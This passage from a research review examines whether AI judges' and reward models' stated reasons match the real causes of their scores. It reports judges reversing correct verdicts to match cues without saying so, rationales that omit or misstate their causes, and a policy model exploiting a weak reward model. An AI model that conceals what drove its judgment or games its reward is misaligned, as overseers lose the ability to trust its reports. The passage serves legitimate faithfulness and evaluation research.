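*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) looks more closely at how a cue can override evidence. Its judges, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, were agents that investigated a case before giving a verdict. The researchers had another model classify the cases in which a cue had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In these cases, the most capable judges usually investigated much as they had without the cue and stated the correct conclusion, then reversed it to match the cue. Smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon.

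A reader could notice the reversal in such a case from the whole record, but might miss it after seeing only the final verdict and a few quotations.

### Trusting an incomplete record

Judges in real use often receive information from a tool or database that they have good reason to trust. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested what happens when that information has gaps. Four judges checked whether answers cited RFCs that were still in force. RFCs are numbered publications that include the internet's technical standards. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, so the researchers knew the right answers.

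One question asks which document specifies "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" as of October 2026. The answer cites RFC 6312, from July 2011. The judge could also see RFC 6342, which replaced RFC 6312 a month later and has the same title and abstract. But the researchers had removed mention of the replacement from the judge's record, so it listed RFC 6312 as "in force".

They did this for 24 of 48 replacements. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught from the titles, dates and abstracts alone, and how many it caught when it also had the incomplete record.

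| Judge | Caught without the record | Caught with the record | Passed without any comment | Reported a conflict when given a code for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 23 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 24 | 3 |

The judges missed many replacements that they could find from the texts. They usually said nothing about these replacements, and they never remarked that the record and the texts disagreed. Every judge also caught fewer replacements when the researchers removed a different random half of them, although the two halves shared 12 cases.

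The judges were silent partly because the reply format asked for an explanation only when they found a problem. The last column comes from a later, exploratory run in which the judge could also report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so in 14 cases, so it could often recognise the conflict it had not reported before. The other judges rarely or never used the new option.

Trusting the record was reasonable. Some of the other test answers cited documents that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced. When GPT-5.5 had only the texts, it wrongly called 8 of these 48 documents outdated. When it also had the record, which was correct about these documents, it made no such mistakes.

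When the researchers warned the judges that the record omitted some replacements, Gemini caught 22 of the 24 outdated citations, GPT-5.5 caught 23 and Claude caught 17, but Gemma improved only to 5. GPT-5.5's false alarms also returned to 8. As Shah and colleagues suggest, the judges seem to have stopped relying on the record and gone back to the texts, without comparing the two case by case. Changing "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" helped much less, and no judge returned to its earlier level.

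### An omitted cause and a cited one can both be real

When a cue changes the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale omits a cause. If the judge picks one story as more vivid, then picks the other as more vivid after the labels are swapped, vividness alone didn't determine the verdict, because the stories stayed the same.

A grader can fail to mention a cue that influenced its score and still cite evidence that affected the score. Suppose the label "written by a teacher" raises the score of the bicycle-lane essay from 4.0 to 4.5, and the grader quotes the sentence about injuries on Mill Street both with and without the label. If replacing that sentence with a vague one lowers both scores by one point, the citation identifies a real cause and the rationale omits another. If both scores stay the same, the sentence played no part. The label test can't distinguish these cases,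 because in both the label raises the score by half a point and the rationale doesn't mention it.

An experimenter can tell these cases apart only by varying both the label and the cited passage in the same experiment. Marioriyad and colleagues varied only the labels, so their results show that the judges' reasons were often incomplete, but not how many of the qualities they praised also influenced their choices.

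## What reward models respond to, compared with the reasons they give

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so it gives no rationale to check. To find out why it scored one response above another, researchers have to edit the responses and see how the score changes. The same approach could test the reasons that generative reward models write, but most studies of those reasons have compared them with human reasons.

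### Rewriting a response twice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model favours long answers. The obvious method is to compare the average reward of long and short answers. But the long answers may also be better informed or better formatted, and the comparison credits length with all of that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, ask instead how the reward would change if one attribute of a response changed and nothing else did. They call this the average treatment effect:

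ATE = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

Here R is the reward, X is the prompt, Y(1) is the response with the attribute and Y(0) is the same response without it.

A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so the researchers had GPT-4o write the other and told it to change nothing else. GPT-4o still made other changes, such as nearly always correcting typos, which raised the reward regardless of how the attribute changed. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite its own rewrite to restore the attribute, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites include the typo corrections, so the effect of those corrections cancels out.

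Write Re(y, w) for response y rewritten so that the attribute is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). The estimate for one response is then

- if the original has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if the original lacks it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and the average over all responses estimates the ATE.

The researchers tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows the rewards for two reviews, the first with typos in 30% of its words.

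| Opening of the review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great" | −7.6 | −5.6 ("Great to see") | −5.6 ("It was great") | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| "My girlfriend" | −5.2 | −5.2 ("An ex-girlfriend") | −5.1 ("My ex-girlfriend") | 0.0 | −0.1 |

With one rewrite, opening with a vowel seems to lower these reviews' scores by a point on average, but with two rewrites the average drop is 0.05 points. Across the full dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

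The errors cancel only if GPT-4o makes the same kinds of error in both directions and those errors shift the reward by an amount that doesn't depend on the attribute. If a rewriter padded responses to make them more helpful and trimmed them to make them less helpful, the first condition would fail, and the estimated effect of helpfulness would include an effect of length.

On several leading reward models of the time, the method found much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than simply comparing averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long answers may be mostly an artifact of how people had measured it.

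The correction would also be useful for LLM judges. When Matton and colleagues had a language model edit one concept in a medical question, for instance, some of the effect they measured may have come from other changes the editing model made.

### Proposing a reason and testing it in both directions

*RATE* needs someone to choose the attribute, and it gives an average over many responses, not an explanation of one score. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model to propose explanations. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses scored by the reward model, then writes short statements of what the higher-scoring response does differently.

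Another model then tests each proposed reason by editing the responses. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the reward. The reason passes if both rewards change as expected. The researchers first trained the explainer to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o, then tested its own proposals and trained it to favour the kinds that passed.

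One prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. Both responses were wrong. One worked through the steps to v = 24 and got a reward of 4.8, and the other just stated v = 4 and got 2.4. The explainer's hypothesis was that the step-by-step explanation increased the reward. Adding steps to the short response raised its reward by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its reward by 3.6. The steps therefore seem to be one reason the long response scored higher, although they are a poor reason to prefer a wrong answer.

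The researchers then tested three reasons for each of 300 new pairs of responses. The table shows the percentage that passed in both directions, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer. The first column of results comes from an older method that picks from a preset list of attributes.

| Reward model | Preset attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer before training on test results | Explainer after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
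| FsfairX | 21 | 36 | 32 | 48 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23 | 35 | 27 | 41 |
| RM-Mistral | 19 | 38 | 38 | 43 |

Training on the test results helped, but more than half of the proposed reasons still failed. GPT-4o's reasons failed more often, although many probably sounded convincing.

A pass is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because any movement in the right direction counts. One reason passed with a rise of 5.6 and a fall of only 0.3. If the edits moved rewards up or down at random, a quarter of the reasons would pass, which is about the rate for the preset attributes. The true chance rate could be higher, because an arbitrary edit would probably tend to lower the reward of a response picked for its high reward and raise that of a response picked for its low reward. Testing unrelated edits of the same size would measure the chance rate, as random deletions do in tests of cited passages.

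The edits don't always isolate the feature. One prompt asked "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed reason was that the better response answered the question directly. To add this feature, the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of a muddled answer. The edit raised the reward by 2.7, but it also made the answer more accurate.

Testing in both directions, however, gives some protection against the typo problem. An editing model that polishes every response it edits would tend to raise the reward in both tests, so the removal test would fail.

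Retraining experiments also give some practical evidence that the reasons identify real causes. He et al. collected reasons that had passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with human preferences. They then retrained each model on examples in which the worse response had one of the features these reasons named, such as padding or needlessly formal wording. On a benchmark of responses that exploit such weaknesses, FsfairX improved from 70.2 to 77.8, compared with 74.8 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RM-Mistral improved from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 for ordinary data, but Skywork-Reward-V2 hardly benefited.

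### Matching a model's reasons with human ones

Generative reward models write reasons for their judgments, and human annotators have often explained their preferences on the same material. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the annotators' reasons also appear in a model's reasoning.

The study used 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compare two responses and explain their choice. GPT-5 split the explanations into separate points, about four per comparison, and left out vague remarks. The model being tested had to list five reasons in order of importance and then give its verdict. Another model scored how well each reason matched each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason could match only one point, so a single broad remark couldn't count more than once.

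The resulting measure is called rationale consistency:

RC = (1/N) × sum over the N comparisons of S(k) / H(k)

H(k) is the number of human points for comparison k, and S(k) is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters each for a product called Tips. The annotators preferred response B and made four points: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over the limit, while B failed to mention playing "in advance". OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked B. o3's reasons matched three of the four points, so it scored 0.75. The smaller o3-mini matched none and scored 0. It praised B's emoji, clear labels and a heading describing the ads as under 100 characters, apparently without checking their length.

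Across the dataset, the two models picked the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower rationale consistency than Gemini 3 Pro, though their accuracy was similar. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on this measure.

The scores don't seem to depend much on which model does the matching, since two quite different ones gave nearly identical results. The ranking of models was also similar (a rank correlation of 0.85) on 207 creative-writing comparisons that other annotators had explained.

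It is harder to say how low 0.4 is, because the human list pools comments from several annotators (three in the examples the paper prints), and GPT-5 was told to keep only points about faults. A single careful annotator might also miss many of the pooled points, and a model gets little credit for correctly naming a strength. Scores for individual annotators would be a useful comparison.

Wang and colleagues call a correct preference with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training, and nothing in these results suggests o3-mini was pretending.

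### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The researchers then trained generative reward models on both verdicts and reasons. The training reward was the product of two parts:

reward = (1 if the preference is correct, otherwise 0) × (average precision of the reasons)

Average precision depends on how many human points the model finds and how early it lists them. If there are four human points and the model's first and third reasons match, then 1 of 1 reasons has matched after the first and 2 of 3 have matched after the third, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42. If the first two reasons had matched instead, it would be (1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the model's preference is wrong, the score is zero regardless of its reasons.

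| | Before training | Trained on verdicts alone | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, which agrees with the earlier finding in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that such training lowered accuracy on individual criteria. On HelpSteer3, rewarding the reasons made them better than they had been before training, but on creative writing it left them little better than before.

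Training on both also improved the verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 82.9% accuracy across two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% after training on verdicts alone. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 84.6%, compared with 80.3%.

*EnGRICH* retested this reward in October 2026 and found no such gain. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9% accuracy both with and without the reward for reasons, while Gemma3-12B averaged slightly lower with it (66.6% against 67.4%). The comparison was uneven, however, because the models trained on reasons saw only the 12,000 examples that had human critiques, while the others saw all 60,000.

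### Correct preferences with unsound reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied the same problem with a stricter, yes-or-no check. In their main example, someone has frozen during a presentation and feels terrible. Response A sympathises and offers some tips in a bulleted list, while response B lectures about the amygdala. The reward model correctly prefers A, but gives the bulleted list as its reason, whereas the reference explanation is that A shows empathy.

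They call this spurious correctness and measure it as

S-Corr = (correct preferences whose reasons fail the check) ÷ (all correct preferences)

To pass the check, a rationale has to include the main factors in the reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and judged whether each rationale passed. It wrote the HelpSteer3 references by summarising human annotators' comments, but for the other two benchmarks it saw only the correct preference and had to supply the reasons itself. Its own rationales had the lowest failure rate on all three benchmarks, between 1.6% and 5.6%. The researchers compared its judgments with those of human annotators, but the other models' failure rates may still partly measure how much they reason like Gemini.

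With that caveat, unsound reasons were common. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 12% for GPT-5 with long reasoning, 21% for GPT-5's chat version, and 59% for RRM-32B, a specialised reward model. Long reasoning usually lowered the rate, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 25% to 30%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often gave the correct preference with a flawed critique, but very rarely reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning. One reason is that a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time.

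Unsound reasons also seem to matter for later training. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but RRM-32B had a higher rate of unsound reasons (59%, compared with 40%). The researchers used each as the reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks. The other copy's performance collapsed, presumably because it had learned to exploit whatever RRM-32B was actually rewarding.

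Across the reward models in the study, the share of preferences that were both correct and soundly explained correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the later performance of the models they trained, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. However, the study compared only a handful of reward models, and several were versions of the same two Qwen models. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 also varied by only about three points, which makes a correlation with accuracy hard to detect.

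Lai and colleagues then trained reward models that earned a reward only when the preference was correct and the reasons passed the check. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, this reduced the rate of unsound reasons from 40% to 29%, whereas training on preferences alone raised it to 47%. Qwen3-8B also performed better when trained with the reward model that had been trained on reasons, averaging 61.7 over eight benchmarks against 59.4.

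### Good reasons and real reasons

Both studies compare a model's reasons with those of people or a stronger model, which shows whether the reasons are good but not whether they caused the preference. For example, a reward model that always picks the longer response could learn to write what annotators tend to write about such pairs. It would then get top scores for both its verdict and its reasons whenever the longer response was better.

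The check can also fail a faithful rationale. The reward model that cited a bulleted list as its reason for preferring the sympathetic response may have been reporting its real reason. When training withholds the reward for that rationale, the model may stop favouring lists, or it may keep favouring them and cite empathy instead. Both changes would lower the rate of spurious correctness, but the second would leave readers worse informed than before.

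*RewardExplainer* shows that a bad reason can still be the real basis of a reward model's score, as with the steps that led to the wrong value of v. Reasons of this kind are the most useful for finding faults in a reward model.

Comparing reasons with a reference doesn't establish that they support the verdict, as Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification*. They check whether the rationale's claims are sound, whether it covers the important issues and whether it supports the stated preference. To check support, they calculate the minimum that the verified claims guarantee. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and style 0.4, and each is scored from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). A rationale for choosing A establishes a score of at least 0.5 on accuracy but doesn't mention style, so the style score could be as low as −1. The guaranteed support is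 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.1, which is not enough to justify choosing A. If the rationale had also established that A and B were equal on style, the guaranteed support would be 0.3.

This is a better test of an argument than resemblance to a human one. But it too uses only the written text, and a model could produce a valid argument for a choice it had made on other grounds. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states that a reward model can't distinguish genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalization if it sees only the text. It also describes work by Chua and Evans on how often models mention a cue that influenced them. Models trained only for correct outcomes mentioned such cues more often than models whose training had also rewarded how the reasoning read. The survey calls this measure narrow, but the result suggests caution in rewarding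 explanations for how they read.

### Do the training results show that the reasons matter?

Both studies offer some indirect evidence that the reasons are connected to the verdict, because teaching a model to write better reasons usually made its verdicts more accurate. These models write their reasons first, so a statement that an advertisement is over the limit can affect the verdict that follows. But training on reasons could also improve the model's internal assessment of quality, which might then improve its verdicts and its reasons separately.

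The collapse of the model trained with RRM-32B also suggests that the features a reward model cites drive its preferences. RRM-32B cites superficial features and was easy to exploit, as one would expect if it relied on them. Another possible explanation, again, is that weaker graders both write worse reasons and have worse preferences.

Sun and colleagues found that training on the quality of rationales made judges less sensitive to the order of the two responses. The share of comparisons that a judge got right in both orders was up to 14.8 points higher for trained judges than for untrained ones. This is progress, because order shouldn't affect a verdict, but the figure doesn't show what the trained judges relied on instead.

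Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the model learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its reasoning. So a model can write human-like reasons and then not follow them, even when it writes them first. Multiplying the rewards for reasons and verdict prevents most visible contradictions, because the model now needs the right verdict as well, but it does not require the model to base its verdict on its reasons.

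### Tests that change the reasons

An experimenter can test this more directly by removing or replacing a model's reasons before it chooses. The main experiments of Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues leave the reasons as the model wrote them, but *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) includes this more direct test on a related task, in which a model picks the better of two actions in a simulated household. The test used 400 pairs that the model had not seen in training.

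| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own rationale | – | 86.5% |
| Correct with no rationale | – | 80.75% |
| Correct after an inserted wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the inserted rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The trained model usually chose correctly without writing any reasons, so it didn't need a rationale for most of its choices. But a wrong rationale still lowered its accuracy by 36 points. Before training, the model followed the wrong rationale about four times in five. Measured by written-evidence effect, training made the model's reasons less influential, though it also made the model much harder to mislead. A reward model trained to be accurate might change in the same way, since it can always judge the responses directly.

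Developers could reward a model for relying on its reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) does this by scrambling the written reasoning while keeping the content of each step, and reports gains in both accuracy and faithfulness. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a reward for causally important reasoning left accuracy about the same. Both papers study models that solve problems, not reward models.

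The add-and-remove test from *RewardExplainer* would also work on the reasons a generative reward model gives for its own judgments. For example, o3 rejected response A partly because its advertisements broke the 100-character limit. An experimenter could shorten the advertisements to fit the limit, make other edits that leave them too long, and compare how often o3 prefers A after each kind of edit. Response A also lacks the product's name, which might be enough on its own for o3 to reject it, so the experimenter would also need to test a version with both faults fixed. Deletion tests have to remove redundant passages together for the same reason.

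## Evidence from inside the model

The tests so far change what a grader reads or writes and then check the score. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also study the calculation in between. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Studies of AI graders mostly use four tools on them:

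- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from activations, such as which of two answers people prefer. If it succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about that preference.
- Patching means running the model on two inputs and copying some activations from the first run into the second. If the second score moves towards the first, the copied activations carry part of the difference.
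- Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations at one layer. The direction often comes from the average difference between two kinds of text, such as essays with good and bad grammar.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features match recognisable things, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

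### Three levels of evidence

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose a grader gives the invented bicycle-lane essay a 4 and cites the sentence about injuries on Mill Street as specific evidence.

1. A probe can read from the activations that the essay contains specific evidence.
2. Changing that signal inside the model changes the score.
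3. The grader used that signal when it gave this essay a 4.

The citation is faithful only if something like the third claim is true. The second claim doesn't establish the third, because an experimenter may be able to change the score in a way that the model's own processing did not. Mukherjee and Sitaram provide evidence for the first two claims about judges' preferences but do not settle the third.

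For the first claim, 50 open-weight judges compared pairs of answers from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the better-looking answer is the worse one. A probe was then trained on each judge's activations, using human labels.

| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, averaged over both answer orders | 0.456 |
| Always picking the shorter answer | 0.799 |
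| Probe on the judge's activations | 0.846 |
| Probe after removing the influence of nine surface features | 0.686 |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The surface features included length, position and formatting. The probe still did much better than chance without them, so the activations contained other information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. But the probe, unlike the judges, had learned from human labels, and it may have combined information that the judges never put together. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges had reached the right preference and then reported the wrong one.

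The gap was also much smaller on ordinary material. Across eight benchmarks, agreement with human labels was 0.117 higher for a simpler probe than for the judges' original verdicts, but on one benchmark it was only about 0.01 higher. Gains were largest where answer length alone predicted the human label.

For the second claim, the researchers intervened on 41 of the judges. Patching could reverse a verdict starting about 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict could not be read directly until about 91%. They also found attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) that contributed to the judges' tendency to favor an answer because of its position. Switching off the most important of these heads reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads.

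How early patching could change a judge's verdict was almost unrelated to how much the probe improved on that verdict (a correlation of 0.06). Removing a direction linked to length eliminated the judges' bias towards long answers but did not make them agree with people more often.

### Steering a judge towards an unfair score

*Inside the Unfair Judge* applies steering to the irrelevant cues that graders often leave out of their rationales. It added seven kinds of cue to answers that judges scored from 1 to 10. The most damaging was a note saying, for example, that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Such notes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points.

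The researchers compared the judge's activations for the same answer with and without a cue, in cases where the cue had clearly changed the score. This gave them a direction for each kind of cue. When they added the direction to an answer without the cue, the judge scored it as if the cue were there. When they subtracted it from an answer with the cue, the score returned close to its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

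The directions were only partly specific to their cues. Using a different cue's direction cut the effect by more than half, but the effect was still at least 2.8 times as large as with a random direction.

This is good evidence for the second level. The researchers say they have found a sufficient way to control the score, but that a real cue may affect it by a different route.

The directions could still help detect causes that a rationale omits. On three benchmarks it had not seen before, a simple predictor based on them predicted which answers would lose at least a point with an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model that read only the text had an AUC of about 0.63. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that a judge's activations before its verdict predict whether swapping two answers will change that verdict. Both methods need access to the judge's activations, so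 a user who sees only a commercial grader's output can't apply them.

### One evaluation, several output formats

The same grader can give conflicting verdicts when the output format changes. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such conflicts in five open models. For each of five tasks, they identified the internal connections that most affected a 1–5 rating and those that most affected a categorical answer to the same question. They call the connections shared by both the Latent Evaluator. The remaining connections, mostly in late layers, seemed to turn the evaluation into either a rating or a category.

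To test this, they recorded the Latent Evaluator's activations while the model processed a prompt that deserved the top rating. They then copied those activations into a run where the model would normally have given a negative categorical answer. If the two formats share an evaluation, the answer should become positive. The table shows how often this happened, as a percentage.

| Model | Grammatical acceptability | Logical inference | Sentence similarity | Review sentiment | Answer preference |
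|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 4 | – | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5 |

The evidence for a common evaluation is strong for Qwen2.5-7B but mixed for the other models. The answer changed more than half the time in only 7 of the 24 combinations. Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the output stage, partly because steering along a single direction still changed ratings where copying the whole pattern failed. But they acknowledge that the Latent Evaluator's activations may themselves depend on the format in those cases.

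If a rating and a yes-or-no answer can both misrepresent the same underlying evaluation, a written rationale might too, since it is another output format. The study didn't test this.

### When activations agree with experts better than the score does

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with their activations, one criterion at a time. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 27 billion parameters, rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features active mainly for summaries that experts had rated well, or mainly for those they had rated badly. They trained probes on these features using 1,280 of the summaries and tested the probes on the other 320.

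The table shows agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
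| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better than the judges in seven of eight cases, though the differences for relevance were within the margin of error. The probes had an advantage because they learned from expert ratings and the judges did not. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers trained a predictor on the judges' own score outputs. It did better than the reported scores but still worse than the probes.

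The judges may have disagreed with the experts about fluency because the summaries were entirely in lower case and the prompt told the judges to look for formatting problems. Untrained human raters also disagreed with the experts (−0.39). So the judges may have applied the instructions as written while their activations also contained information about what experts mean by fluency. As Haldar and colleagues say, their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that a judge uses these features when it scores.

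Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric. The tasks differed, and each of their two rubric datasets had only 80 human scores, which is little data for training a probe. Whether a score omits useful information probably depends on the task and the prompt.

When a judge's score differs from the signal in its activations, its rationale may describe neither. Suppose a judge gives a summary 2 for fluency because it has no capital letters, while its activations contain a signal that matches the experts' score of 5. If the judge then quotes a slightly clumsy phrase as evidence, the quotation is accurate, but the phrase did not produce the 2, and it doesn't reflect the internal signal, which corresponds to a fluent summary.

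Features from a sparse autoencoder helped to predict expert ratings, but they did not explain those ratings in terms that a reader could compare with a citation. Although researchers can read such features directly, the available descriptions of Gemma's selected features are about numbers and code, not summaries.

### One control or several?

Essay graders often give separate comments, each with its own quotations, for grammar, vocabulary and other criteria. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined whether 25 open models represent such criteria separately and whether each criterion has its own influence on the score. The models had up to 10 billion parameters and scored 75 responses from an English test for college students in Taiwan.

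At the best layer, probes explained an average of 77% of the variation in human scores for full essays. To find a direction for each criterion, the researchers had another model damage good responses in one respect at a time. A grammar edit, for example, produced "Three tour will be give." Two trained raters independently identified the intended fault in every damaged response.

For longer responses, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct. Five of the six raised the score when added to a response with the matching fault, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. But a direction for the wrong criterion, such as vocabulary when the fault was grammar, worked almost as well on average. Across all comparisons, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more, or 1.74% of the effect.

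Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria don't work as independent controls, but this is hard to establish because the models gave only one overall score. If a grader kept separate marks for grammar and vocabulary and added them up, raising either mark would raise the total. The criteria could therefore have similar effects on the overall score even if the controls were fully separate.

In a more convincing check, they removed the part that all the directions for a task shared. The remainder no longer raised the score, which suggests that most of the effect came from a general signal of quality.

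If so, a grader could quote verb errors under "grammar" and repeated words under "vocabulary" while the same overall impression determined both marks. Researchers call this a halo effect, and human raters are prone to it too. Testing for it would require separate grammar and vocabulary scores, to see whether steering grammar changes only the grammar mark. It would also require better graders, because these were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and their scores correlated only modestly with human ones (a median of 0.41).

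### Did the decision come before the evidence?

If a grader post-rationalizes, its score is set before it writes its evidence. Xu found that token probabilities at the verdict come too late to test this, but a probe can examine earlier points.

Studies of other tasks show that models can make decisions before writing out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering the model's activations changed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

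How early a model settles on an answer varies with the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measured how far a model's internal answer ran ahead of its written reasoning. The result for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on the relatively easy MMLU questions and 0.012 on the much harder GPQA Diamond. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe could barely predict a model's decision from the first three quarters of its reasoning, but predicted it almost perfectly at the end. Graders might likewise settle on a score early for an obviously weak essay and late for a borderline one.

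Even if a probe can predict a grader's score early, the grader may not have decided on it yet. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that the answer a probe detects may be only a candidate the model is about to write down, not its final answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends checking whether the answer persists through later steps and whether interventions change it. For a grader, an experimenter could stop the model at several points in its evidence list, ask for a score each time and compare these scores with the probe's predictions.

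### From the cited passage to the score

No published study appears to have traced a score through the model back to the passage the grader cited. Vasava and Jiang (2026) come closest in *Beyond Scores*. They had GPT-4o insert one small error, such as a wrong name, number or preposition, into each of a set of news summaries and record which words had changed. Two judges, Themis and Prometheus, rated the summaries from 1 to 5 with and without the error.

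The researchers then patched activations from the correct summary into the run with the error and measured how much of the difference this restored:

recovery = (patched score − score with error) ÷ (score without error − score with error)

Patching at the changed words had the most effect in the first few of the 32 layers. Around layers 13 to 15, attention carried the information to the position where the judge would write its rating. The rating became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Researchers can therefore trace the influence of a few words through to a score.

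These judges output only a number, so there were no citations to check. The researchers also excluded summaries where the error hardly changed the rating. That made sense for their purpose, but a study of citations would need those cases, because a grader might quote an error that had no effect on its score.

Citations have been easier to study in question answering. Besides the reliance on matching names, van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the main influences on whether it cited its document. Amplifying the citation-promoting components by 20% made more than 90% of missing citations appear, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. So in that model, whether it cited the document could change without the answer changing.

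An experiment on graders could combine the two approaches. It would need many essays like the one on bicycle lanes and an open-weight grader that writes its evidence before its score.

1. Have the grader mark the original essay and keep its evidence list, which quotes the Mill Street sentence.
2. Replace that sentence in the essay with a vague one of the same length. Keep the old list word for word and obtain a new score.
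3. Run the altered essay again, but copy in the original activations at the positions of the evidence list. This measures how much of the sentence's effect reaches the score through the list.
4. Copy in the original activations at the positions of the essay instead, while holding those of the list at their altered values. This measures the effect that bypasses the list.
5. Repeat all of this with uncited sentences.
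6. Find the components that select the quotation and weaken them until the grader quotes something else, then check whether the score changes.

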